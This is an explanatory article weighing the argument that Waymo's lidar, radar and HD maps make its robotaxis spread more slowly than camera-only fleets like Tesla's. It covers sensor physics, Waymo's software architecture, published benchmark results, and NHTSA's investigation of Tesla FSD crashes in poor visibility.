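# Waymo's lidar robotaxis and the argument that sensors and maps make them spread more slowly than camera-only fleets

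## What is Waymo's robotaxi programme, and why is it said to scale slowly?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service in American cities with robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with a computer driving and nobody behind the wheel. Passengers hail them with a phone app. The cars use cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), and they rely on detailed maps that Waymo makes before it starts service in a city.

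Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, sense the road with cameras alone, and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker, has said since 2019 that lidar and high-precision maps are mistakes. Some engineers and commentators agree, at least about the economics. They argue that Waymo's equipment makes each car expensive and that mapping slows its launch in each new city, so camera-only fleets will spread faster and overtake it. This is known as the scaling argument. In the industry, to "scale" means to add cars, cities and rides without cost and effort growing in proportion.

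### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The Society of Automotive Engineers, an American standards body, publishes a scale of automated driving from 0 to 5. Most of the dispute over robotaxis concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a human watches the road and takes over when it errs. Many new cars have some form of this driver assistance. At Level 4, or "driverless" operation, no human in the car has any responsibility for driving, but the car operates only within set limits of place and weather. Level 5 would remove those limits. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described Level 5 as handling mountain roads and extreme winter weather in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”*, and avoided giving a date for it.

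Waymo's terms "rider-only" and "fully autonomous" and Tesla's term "unsupervised" all mean driverless. A robotaxi can also carry passengers before it is driverless, with a safety monitor on board, an employee who intervenes if the software errs. A count of robotaxis, or of robotaxi cities, may therefore mix driverless and supervised services.

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether driver assistance can grow into driverless operation. Tesla sells driver assistance in many countries and is trying to improve the software until it no longer needs a human. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a company blog post from August, calls that route "a false summit". Dolgov was a little more careful in March 2026 on Cheeky Pint, an interview podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He called driver assistance and driverless operation "fundamentally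 two different problems", but allowed that some of the work carries over and did not rule out that a company could move from one to the other.

### Sensors, maps and service areas

Cameras record colour and fine detail, which lets software read signs and traffic lights, but their pictures get worse in darkness and glare. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses a second and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings from their reflections, by day or night. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its resolution is much lower, but it measures speed directly and copes far better with fog, snow and heavy rain. Waymo's software combines all three into a single estimate of what is around the car, rather than switching between sensors as conditions change.

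A high-definition (HD) map records lanes, kerbs, signs and signals to within centimetres. Its most basic use is localisation, or working out the car's exact position. The software matches live sensor data against the map, without depending on satellite positioning, and 9to5Google cites Waymo's figure of 10 centimetres for the accuracy. The map also supplies features that do not change from day to day, so the onboard computer can use its processing power for pedestrians, other cars and roadworks. Waymo calls this advance information a "prior", which the sensors can correct. When one car encounters a closed road, the whole fleet receives the update.

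Robotaxis accept rides only inside a service area, which the company sets and gradually enlarges. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 Waymo was extending its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within about a week. The number of cities is therefore a rough measure of growth, since a company may serve a few neighbourhoods of a city or most of its metropolitan area, and a good deal of expansion happens in cities it already serves.

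### From one Prius to fourteen cities

The programme began in 2009, when about a dozen Google engineers, including Dolgov, put off-the-shelf sensors and a PC into a Toyota Prius to find out how difficult self-driving would be. In 2015 the project gave Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, a ride on public streets in Austin, Texas. In 2017 it began running cars around Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody behind the wheel, and in 2020 Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public there.

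That first service covered mostly Chandler, a Phoenix suburb that Dolgov describes as medium to low in complexity, and used Chrysler Pacifica minivans with the fourth generation of Waymo's hardware and software. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the aim was to learn every part of the work somewhere easy, from building and testing the system to running it around the clock with customers. For the fifth generation, on the Jaguar I-PACE, Waymo gathered driving data from all over the United States and targeted the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. It also rebuilt the software, replacing a system of many small AI models for separate tasks with one that has AI at its core. Dolgov considers this the one big discontinuity in the company's history and the reason it can now open several cities in parallel.

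Waymo's expansion has sped up. The company took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying outside riders in four cities. Early in 2026, it opened four new cities to riders in a single day. In September, it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its plans for the year also included London and Tokyo.

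Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week that September, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Defenders of the scaling argument mostly accept that Waymo is ahead. Their argument is about how fast fleets will grow from here, and what sort of company can reach hundreds of thousands of cars rather than thousands.

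### The cost premise

The simplest part of the argument is that the equipment costs money. A Waymo car needs lidar units, radar units and a powerful computer as well as cameras, and on the I-PACE, Waymo adds all this to a finished car that another company designed for a human driver. At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and "expensive and unnecessary". Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* quotes these remarks alongside Waymo's answer seven years later. In *Cybercab Scale-up*, a September post on the robotics newsletter It Can Think!, Paxton (2026) judges Waymo's vehicle "almost certainly" much more expensive than the Cybercab, the robotaxi that Tesla designed without a steering wheel or pedals. An earlier post on the same newsletter, *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up*, noted that Tesla built its cars in-house and much more cheaply per unit, but trailed Waymo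 at running a taxi service.

Expensive cars could slow expansion in two ways. The first is that a given sum buys fewer of them. The second is that if every ride has to recover more hardware cost, the service makes sense only where cars stay busy, and places with less demand have to wait. Either could be true without the other. A company with a very rich parent might absorb the capital cost for years and still find that its rides were too expensive for smaller towns.

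The argument that expensive sensors slow Waymo's expansion is stronger if its cars remain much more expensive than camera-only cars, and if hardware makes up a large share of the cost of a ride compared with cleaning, charging, insurance and staff, which both kinds of fleet must pay for. A rapid fall in sensor prices would weaken it. Sensors also add less to the cost of each mile in a robotaxi than they would in a private car, because a robotaxi drives many more miles.

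Waymo says it is closing the gap. In February 2026 it announced that its sixth-generation system would begin driverless operation, and described a "streamlined configuration that drives down costs" (Waymo, 2026). Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the new hardware costs a fraction of the old and is comparable to a fancy driver-assistance system on a new car. Ordinary automotive radar now costs tens of dollars, and Dolgov expects lidar prices to fall in the same way. Waymo has a commercial interest in these claims, though, and Dolgov gave no price for the full set of hardware.

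### The mapping premise

Musk has two objections to maps, and only one is about how fast a fleet can expand. In the 2019 remarks that 9to5Google quoted, he called high-precision maps a "really bad idea" that makes the system "extremely brittle", and said that Tesla had tried high-precision lane lines, decided this was "a huge mistake" and backed out. Brittleness is a problem with the driving, since a car that relies too heavily on a stored map may behave badly when the road changes.

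The scaling argument also rests on maps, which have to be made before a service can start. When Waymo announced in August 2026 that it would come to Germany, its first step was to map a city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, as Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported. A company that needs no such map could in principle start its service wherever it already has cars. In January 2025, when Musk promised on an earnings call to launch a paid robotaxi service by June, Fortune (2025) wrote that rivals relied on lidar and detailed maps and that Tesla's approach "may allow it to scale faster". On the same call, Musk argued for cameras by saying that people drive "without shooting lasers out of their eyes".

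Paxton offers some evidence for the premise. Tesla's driver assistance already works in many countries, and Wayve, a company with a similar learning-based approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Both show that software can handle streets it has never mapped in detail. But neither is a driverless taxi service, and Paxton acknowledges this, adding that the question has largely been one of reliability.

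Preparing a city involves a good deal besides mapping, which the short form of the argument omits. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that Waymo could not simply drop its San Francisco system into London, because it had to collect data, specialise the software and validate the result. A camera-only company that takes safety seriously would have to do much of this too. Waymo even says maps save time, because they "jump-start" its validation and allow a driverless service from the first trip.

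Testing the claim that maps slow Waymo's expansion requires separating mapping from the other work of opening a city. It would be strong evidence for the claim if the wait between the first mapping car and the first paying passenger were long, mapping took up most of it, and it did not shrink as Waymo opened more cities. It would also be strong evidence if a rival without maps opened driverless service in comparable cities after much less preparation. Maps are a poor explanation for slow expansion if the wait shrinks steadily, if mapping takes only weeks of a preparation lasting many months, or if camera-only companies also need a season of local testing in each new city.

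### The software premise

The remaining premise is about how a competitor could overtake Waymo. A carmaker has factories, and Tesla already has millions of camera-equipped cars on the road. If software became good enough for driverless operation, such a company could build robotaxis as fast as it builds cars, or perhaps convert existing cars into robotaxis.

The best-known statement of this argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former senior director of AI at Tesla. He said on the podcast *No Priors* in 2024 that Tesla has a software problem while Waymo has a hardware problem, and that "software problems are much easier". Business Insider, which reported the remark, explained that Tesla already has cars all over the world, at a scale far beyond Waymo's, and only has to finish the software that drives them. People listen to Karpathy on this because he worked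 at Tesla, but that history is also a reason for some caution about his view.

Others have put the contrast more neutrally. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Uncharted Territories' *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber*, describes a race between Waymo to cut its hardware costs and Tesla to get its system to drive well enough. Paxton sees Tesla "clearly betting" that learning-based software will let it reach more cities more quickly than Waymo, and thinks Tesla can change its cars and software faster because its design is simpler and it controls its own production. Paxton writes that Waymo will be "in a tough position" if Tesla proves that it can outgrow Waymo, but leaves open whether it will. Musk wrote in October 2026 that it "was never a real contest", after Tesla's cars drove more driverless miles in Austin in one week than Waymo's spring average there, though Lambert put Waymo's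 national mileage at about seven times Tesla's.

This premise depends on what "good enough" means. Software that makes a dangerous error once every thousand miles could be a decent assistant, because an attentive human will catch most of the errors. In a driverless fleet covering Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week, the same software would make some 3,900 such errors every week with nobody there to catch them. At one error per million miles, it would make about four. Engineers call improving reliability from 99 per cent to 99.9 and onward "adding nines", and Dolgov repeats the rule of thumb that each further nine takes ten times the work of the one before. If the rule holds, a system that looks nearly finished may have most of its work still to come. But Karpathy's ranking of the two problems could prove right rather suddenly if better AI makes each nine easier to add.

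A camera-only fleet would support the premise if it ran without safety monitors in many cities, had a crash record about as good as Waymo's, and grew faster than Waymo did from a similar starting point. Adding cars alone would be weaker evidence, since a company can always add cars with employees in them. Evidence against the premise would include a safety record that stops improving before it is good enough for driverless operation, or a fleet that has good software but still grows slowly because of depots, permits or demand. Delay is harder to interpret because the premise has no date. Another year without a large camera-only fleet does not refute it, but each such year gives Waymo time to make its cars cheaper and open new cities faster, which matters because the argument is about who reaches large scale first.

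The prediction that camera-only fleets will overtake Waymo requires both that Waymo has a real handicap and that the camera-only software works. If the software doesn't work, Waymo's expensive cars and slow mapping mean only that it grows more slowly than it might. If the software works but Waymo's cars become cheap and its cities quick to open, there may be two fast-growing companies. Lidar and maps are also separate choices, so one could be a handicap while the other does no harm.

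### Waymo's reply

Waymo's general answer is that AI offers no shortcut to self-driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, made this argument in an August 2026 Axios interview, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, published the same day as the ten lessons. He was arguing against relying on end-to-end models, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such systems. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried the approach and found that a purely end-to-end system fell short of its "safety bar" for a fleet as large as its own. Even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car on the road cannot retry after a mistake.

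Thirumalai also denied that better AI could make up for missing equipment. When Waymo trained its models without one or more sensors, visibility was far worse than with cameras, lidar and radar together, and software can do little about something no sensor has detected. Thirumalai said the same of HD maps. A year earlier, at a conference in Las Vegas, the milder claim was that lidar and radar gave "an additional safety net". Fortune (2025) summed up the company's view that using them was the safest way to run a robotaxi service at scale, "at least for now".

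Dolgov conceded on Cheeky Pint that it is "deceptively easy" to get started. One can take an existing model that handles images and text, train it to produce a path for the car instead of words, and it will drive rather well in ordinary conditions. Waymo did this itself and published the result in a paper named EMMA. Dolgov says such a system falls orders of magnitude short of what driverless operation requires. Waymo's own software is also end-to-end in the sense that engineers can train all its layers together, but it keeps explicit representations of objects, roads and signs, partly so that a separate safety check can examine each planned path before the car follows it.

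The two camps' software is more alike than their slogans suggest. Critics often say that Waymo runs on hand-written rules and is therefore fragile and hard to extend. Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*, written before Tesla had given any driverless rides, says this is wrong, or at least several years out of date, though Google's 2009 project probably did work that way.

Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants rivals and regulators to adopt favour the company with the most years of testing and real-world driving data, which is Waymo. Axios judges that this experience gives the argument weight but doesn't settle the matter, since rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route. Waymo's "no shortcut" reply is also mostly about safety. It bears directly on the software premise, because more factories won't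 help if cameras and a single network cannot reach the driverless standard. But it hardly addresses whether lidar makes rides expensive or mapping delays the opening of new cities. On those points Waymo has to rely on its falling hardware costs and its record of opening cities.

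## What do lidar, radar and cameras each add, and can cameras do the job alone?

Whether camera-only software can ever be good enough for driverless operation depends partly on what cameras can detect. Driving software has to work out what is around the car, how far away each thing is and how fast it is moving, and distance is the hardest of these to get from a picture. A car at 110 kilometres an hour that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 155 metres to stop, so the software has to locate a stalled lorry from well beyond that distance.

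### Lidar

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, and a lidar's laser pulse has to reach the object and come back, so

range = speed of light × time / 2

The reflection from an object 200 metres away arrives after 1.33 microseconds (millionths of a second). A timing error of 1 nanosecond, a thousandth of a microsecond, puts the distance off by 15 centimetres, whether the object is 20 or 200 metres away. In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo credits lidar with "millimeter precision". That would take timing to within about 7 trillionths of a second, or averaging over many pulses. In February, Waymo cited centimetre-scale accuracy when describing its new hardware, which is ample for driving.

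Lidar works equally well in the dark, but it records less detail at a distance because its beams spread apart. If neighbouring beams are 0.1 degrees apart, their points land about 9 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 200. A pedestrian who returns about 110 points at 50 metres therefore returns about seven at 200. In *CLOCs-R*, a paper on long-range detection, Beuck (2026) notes that one lidar-based detector misses many distant cars because they return fewer than ten points.

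Fog, rain and snow also scatter laser light. This weakens the reflections from objects behind the droplets or flakes, and falling snow can produce false points. Very reflective road signs can distort the picture around them, though Waymo says it has reduced this problem in its latest units. Lidar does not record colour, so it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) points out that software relying on lidar alone has difficulty telling similar-looking objects apart, particularly small or distant ones.

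### Radar

Car radar commonly works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from an approaching or receding object. An object closing at 30 metres a second shifts a 77-gigahertz echo by about 15 kilohertz. A camera, or a lidar that only times pulses, has to compare positions at successive moments to work out speed.

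The long wavelength also explains radar's low resolution. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna, so an antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate objects only if they are at least a little over 2 degrees apart. At 100 metres that is about 4 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. A simple radar may therefore confuse a stopped car with the sign beside it, or a metal bridge with an obstacle in the road. Engineers have often dealt with this by having the system ignore echoes from things that are not moving, which stops the car braking for bridges but also makes it miss some stopped cars.

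Waymo uses what it calls imaging radar, which builds a denser picture than ordinary radar and tracks the size of objects as well as their distance and speed. Its resolution is closer to lidar's, though Waymo still relies on lidar for detailed shape.

### Cameras and distance

Each pixel in a camera records the light that arrives from one direction and nothing about how far that light has travelled. A full-sized car and a half-sized model at half the distance make the same picture. The classical solution is to use two cameras side by side. An object appears in a slightly different place in each picture, and the shift between the two gets smaller as the object gets farther away. If the cameras measure that shift slightly wrongly, the resulting error in distance is

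δZ ≈ Z² · δd / (f · B)

Here Z is the distance to the object and δZ is the error in it, both in metres. The error in the measured shift is δd and the focal length of the cameras is f, both in pixels. The gap between the cameras is B, in metres. The formula follows from Z = f · B / d, where d is the shift.

Suppose the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, their focal length is 2,000 pixels, and the software can match the two pictures to within a quarter of a pixel. Then f · B is 600, and the errors are as follows.

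| Distance to object | Shift between the pictures | Error from the two cameras | Error from lidar with timing 1 nanosecond off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 12 pixels | 1.0 m | 0.15 m |
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 4.2 m | 0.15 m |
| 200 m | 3 pixels | 16.7 m | 0.15 m |

The error grows with the square of the distance, so an object four times as far away has sixteen times the error. Doubling the number of pixels across the same view or doubling the gap between the cameras would halve every error in the camera column, but the error would still grow with the square of the distance.

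Camera-only driving systems mostly estimate depth with a neural network. The network trains on many pictures or video clips with known distances, often from a lidar recording at the same time, and learns to predict distance from the pictures. It can use the apparent size of familiar things, the point where wheels touch the road, perspective, and how the scene changes as the car moves. Only the cars that collect the training data need the lidar.

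If the network recognises a car, it can calculate the distance from the car's height in the picture and an assumed real height of 1.5 metres. The same error formula applies, with 1.5 metres in place of the 30-centimetre gap, so a quarter-pixel error at 200 metres puts the estimate off by about 3 metres instead of 17. But if the real car is 10 per cent taller than the assumed height, the estimate is also off by about 10 per cent, or about 20 metres at that distance. The error therefore depends on how well training prepared the network for what is on the road, and some objects, such as a fallen mattress or an overturned trailer, have no standard size.

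A car's motion helps its cameras judge depth, but it helps less with objects straight ahead. As the car drives forward, things at the side of the road move quickly across the picture, while something straight ahead hardly shifts and only gets bigger. *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on combining cameras and lidar, says that camera-based methods are still limited by ambiguity about depth, especially for distant, partly hidden or weakly textured objects.

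### Waymo's fifth and sixth generations

Waymo's fifth-generation system, on the Jaguar I-PACE, has 29 cameras and 5 lidars. The sixth generation, which Waymo presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, along with microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo said the sensors' fields of view overlap all around the car, out to 500 metres.

Waymo can use fewer cameras mainly because the new ones have higher resolution. Each has 17 megapixels, which captures about as much detail as three 5-megapixel cameras, so it can cover a wider angle without losing sharpness. Waymo says the new set outperforms the old one with less than half as many cameras, and that each costs about the same as an ordinary car camera. Waymo also moved more of the image processing into its own chips. Short-range lidars around the car's body cover the same area as the cameras and measure the distance to objects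 in the pictures, which is useful close to cyclists or opening car doors.

Waymo has also had to keep the sensors clean, because a driverless car spends long periods on the road with nobody to wipe them. The new hardware has built-in cleaning, which Waymo can adapt for colder cities. Waymo's announcements don't include a comparison of the two generations' detection rates, so the claim that fewer sensors perform better is the company's own judgement. It was confident enough in the new sensors to begin driverless operation with them.

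Waymo dropped 16 of its 29 cameras but only one of its five lidars, and it kept all three types of sensor. Its engineers evidently found that they had more cameras than they needed, but not that cameras made the other sensors unnecessary. The cost per ride of the remaining hardware is a separate question and doesn't depend on resolution.

### From sensor readings to a planned path

The software has to merge the data from the sensors before using it to steer the car. The raw readings first go to chips that Waymo designed for this purpose, according to its *A look under our trunk* (2026). The chips reduce the noise in dark pictures by comparing successive frames, then run neural networks on the camera, lidar and radar data together. They can perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. The onboard computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the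 other fails.

The next stage is a network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder. An encoder turns raw readings into numerical features that later parts of the software can use. Dolgov said in an August 2026 talk, reported in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), that each type of sensor has its own encoder and that the system then merges their results. The output includes explicit objects as well as features that only the other networks can interpret.

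Beuck reviews several research systems that merge camera and lidar data in different ways. PointPainting labels each lidar point with what the camera shows at that spot. This raised one detector's score on nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, from 40.1 to 46.4 out of 100, but it cannot help with an object that returned no lidar points. BEVFusion, a widely used design, places camera and lidar features on a shared overhead map of the scene, but errors in the cameras' depth estimates can leave the two slightly misaligned. CLOCs compares finished detections from the two sensors and adjusts the confidence in each, so it cannot recover an object that the lidar detector never proposed. Merging early preserves more information, but the software must work out exactly which camera pixel belongs with which point in space.

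Alongside the fast encoder, Waymo runs a slower vision-language model, an AI model that handles pictures and text together. Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data. It works from camera pictures and serves more to interpret a scene than to locate objects in it. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn round. Another of Waymo's examples is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and lack the spatial awareness to drive a car alone, so they supply hints while the encoder handles immediate reactions.

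Both feed a third component, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, generates map features and proposes paths for the car. Waymo uses much larger versions of these networks, kept off the car, to train versions small enough to run on board.

The separate safety layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and stops any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo treats this check as essential because it is hard to find out why an end-to-end model made a particular choice. But the layer is itself built with AI, and Waymo's post gives no figure for how often it intervenes. The layer also relies on the positions of objects to predict collisions, so a serious error in measured distance could make both the plan and the check wrong.

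Dolgov said in the same talk that the sensors are "not backups to each other", while Waymo wrote in its 2024 announcement that redundancy provides "safe backup functions". Both statements are true because the sensors normally work together but can also cover for one another. Dolgov showed a car that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not move. It drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors.

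### The case for cameras alone

The oldest argument for camera-only driving is that people already drive by sight, and Musk repeated it on the January 2025 earnings call. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Tesla adopted this view in 2016, reasoning that if a brain and two eyes can drive a car, enough cameras and computing power must be able to as well. Dolgov accepts the premise and calls human sight a "proof of existence".

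The geometry of human eyes strengthens the case for using cameras alone. Our eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, and a person with good vision can detect a difference in angle of roughly 20 seconds of arc, about a 180th of a degree. The formula for two cameras then gives an error of about 60 metres for an object 200 metres away, so drivers do not judge long distances by comparing the views from their two eyes. They use learned cues, as camera-only networks try to do.

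Errors in measuring distance also matter less than they appear to, because braking decisions often depend on the time until impact rather than the distance. Suppose a car ahead is 30 pixels tall in the picture and is growing by 6 pixels a second. Dividing 30 by 6 gives five seconds until impact at the current closing speed, and the software needs neither the distance nor the speed. The method is harder to use for cars far away, because their images grow very slowly.

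Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software may rely on the wrong one when radar and cameras disagree. Acting on a false radar echo could make the car brake unnecessarily, while ignoring a real one could cause a crash. Each additional sensor also needs calibration, software and testing. Dolgov concedes this last point in remarks quoted by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), saying that more sensors mean higher performance "but also means higher complexity". Waymo's response to the problem of disagreement is an encoder that learns from data how much weight to give each sensor, rather than choosing between their separate conclusions.

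Advocates also point out that a camera-only car can avoid an object without recognising it. Tesla's engineers have described a network that divides the space around the car into small blocks and predicts from several cameras' video whether each block is occupied. The network can therefore treat an overturned trailer as an obstacle even if it has no category for one. This addresses a weakness of older camera systems, which could overlook any object outside their list of categories, but the network still has to place the trailer at the right distance. Any robotaxi needs good cameras anyway, because signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed to be seen, so the case for lidar depends on what it adds to cameras.

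Cameras are improving too, and Waymo provides some of the best evidence. It says its new cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while another car's high beams shine into them. Contrary Research describes Waymo's experimental EMMA model as working directly from camera input, without lidar or radar. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, reported that EMMA was expensive to run and could process only a few image frames at a time. The lack of lidar and radar was one of several obstacles to using it alone.

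The human example doesn't show whether today's cameras and networks can match eyes and brains, or whether matching them is enough. Dolgov says that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly human performance, but that Waymo wants its cars to be much safer than people. He thinks that with "weak sensing", safety gains level off "way too early" for that goal.

### Published tests of cameras and lidar

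The nuScenes dataset contains recordings from cars in Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, one 32-beam lidar and five radars. Networks have to find cars, pedestrians and other objects and locate them in three dimensions. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well they find objects while avoiding false alarms. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) also includes errors in position, size, direction and speed. Researchers report both on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

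*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compares three networks that use cameras and lidar but can run with either one missing. Their mAP was between 0.56 and 0.64 with only lidar, and between 0.01 and 0.35 with only cameras. Their NDS was between 0.54 and 0.70 with only lidar, and between 0.11 and 0.42 with only cameras.

This comparison understates what cameras can do. A network that has always been trained with lidar comes to depend on it, and the score of 0.01 mostly reflects that dependence. Detectors designed for cameras from the start do much better. The results are good evidence that lidar makes it much easier to place objects accurately, but they reveal little about the best that cameras could do.

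Weather tests address the objection that lidar, like cameras, fails in fog and snow, but most of them simulate the weather. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), for example, simulated fog blurs the pictures and removes lidar points according to their distance, snow adds false points, and night affects only the cameras. The results of such tests depend heavily on how much the researchers choose to degrade each sensor's data. On a benchmark with 20 types of simulated corruption, *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average mAP of 68.5 out of 100 for a network that combines cameras and lidar, about 7 points better than BEVFusion. The network did less well against a rival in snow, which degrades both sensors at once. Combining sensors helps most when they fail in different conditions, so it helps less in heavy snow.

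*RAF* (2026) tested detectors in bad weather and found that adding lidar to cameras and radar raised average precision, measured on a view from above, from 41.5 to 66.4. Lidar was therefore still very useful in conditions that also degrade it. The paper also gives some support to Musk's argument that conflicting sensors can confuse a network, though the unreliable sensor in this test was the camera. Adding cameras to lidar and radar consistently improved the results in normal weather but sometimes made them worse in bad weather, because rain or snow on the lens acted as noise. Weighting each sensor by its reliability removed most of this harm. Adding the camera then lowered the score in only one of seven comparisons on one measure and two of seven on the other.

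Cameras fare better in tests of planning than in tests of detection. NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes, asks a network to choose a path for the next few seconds and scores it out of 100 on measures such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. *MOJITO* (2026) reports a score of 86.8 for a camera-only version of its planner. Adding lidar by one method did not improve the score, which the researchers blamed on their way of grouping the lidar points, a technique borrowed from work on the shapes of single objects. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only planner that outperforms other published camera-based methods and rivals the leading systems with more sensors.

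A more recent experiment, *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026), used lidar to select the small part of each camera picture that a planner should process. Also feeding lidar features into the planner gave no improvement. When the planner used only 10 per cent of the picture, the average path error was 0.540 metres with those features and 0.537 metres without them. However, removing the three-dimensional positions attached to the selected parts made the results 84 per cent worse when the planner used 25 per cent of the picture. In this experiment, measured geometry was useful mainly for choosing which parts of the picture to process, while Waymo relies on it for much more.

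These findings are compatible because a detection score falls whenever the network puts a car two metres from its true position, but on most roads at most moments that error does not change the path a sensible driver would take. The rare moments when distance matters therefore have little effect on an average planning score. The benchmarks are also small. The standard nuScenes release has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving, which is too short to distinguish software that fails once in 10,000 miles from software that fails once in a million. The published research supports the claim that cameras can drive well in ordinary conditions, but it does not show the level of reliability that the software premise requires.

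Waymo is in a better position to measure this, with more than 200 million driverless miles of recorded data. But neither Thirumalai's Axios interview, with its finding about removing sensors, nor the accompanying blog post, where Waymo writes that "the data is clear", gives any numbers. Readers can't tell how much worse the camera-only version was, in what conditions, or whether Waymo's engineers redesigned the network for cameras or only removed the other inputs. That last distinction matters a lot, given what happens to the networks in *SB-BEVFusion* when they lose their lidar.

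Waymo's public evidence for lidar consists of examples. Dolgov's talk included a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian by the road, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. According to Mathews, Thirumalai showed videos a year earlier in which lidar detected people about to step into the road whom the cameras had missed. These are real camera failures, of the kind that determine whether a car can be driverless. But a company will naturally choose striking clips, and they don't show how often lidar makes the difference.

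### Tesla's software in poor visibility

Independent evidence on camera-only driving in such conditions comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

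NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, in November 2023, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, as Fortune (2024) reported. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

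NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an improved warning system in June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report such crashes for part of the period.

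Tesla tries to deal with glare through what it calls "direct photon counting". This gives the network the camera sensor's raw light readings, before the processing that turns them into an ordinary picture and can wash out bright areas. Tesla said in April 2025 that this eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If so, it would significantly strengthen the case for camera-only cars, because glare is one of the standard arguments for lidar. But in March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the feature or which cars had it. Better light readings also do not help much when dust or fog has blocked the light.

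In its next round of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for all emails, test records and reports connected with "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already handed over. The agency said the document appeared "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla once saw a use for radar in poor visibility, but it doesn't show what the document concluded or whether Tesla's later software has dealt with the problem. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its degraded-visibility warning in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime.

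The case is limited evidence about robotaxis. FSD is driver assistance, and the alleged defect is that it fails to detect when its cameras cannot see properly and to warn the driver in time. Nine crashes among about 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, and NHTSA did not compare those cars with ones that have lidar or radar. Tesla's driverless cars could also run different software or stay off the road in bad weather. The alleged defect is still relevant, because a driverless car has no human to notice fog and so must detect poor visibility more reliably than a car with a driver.

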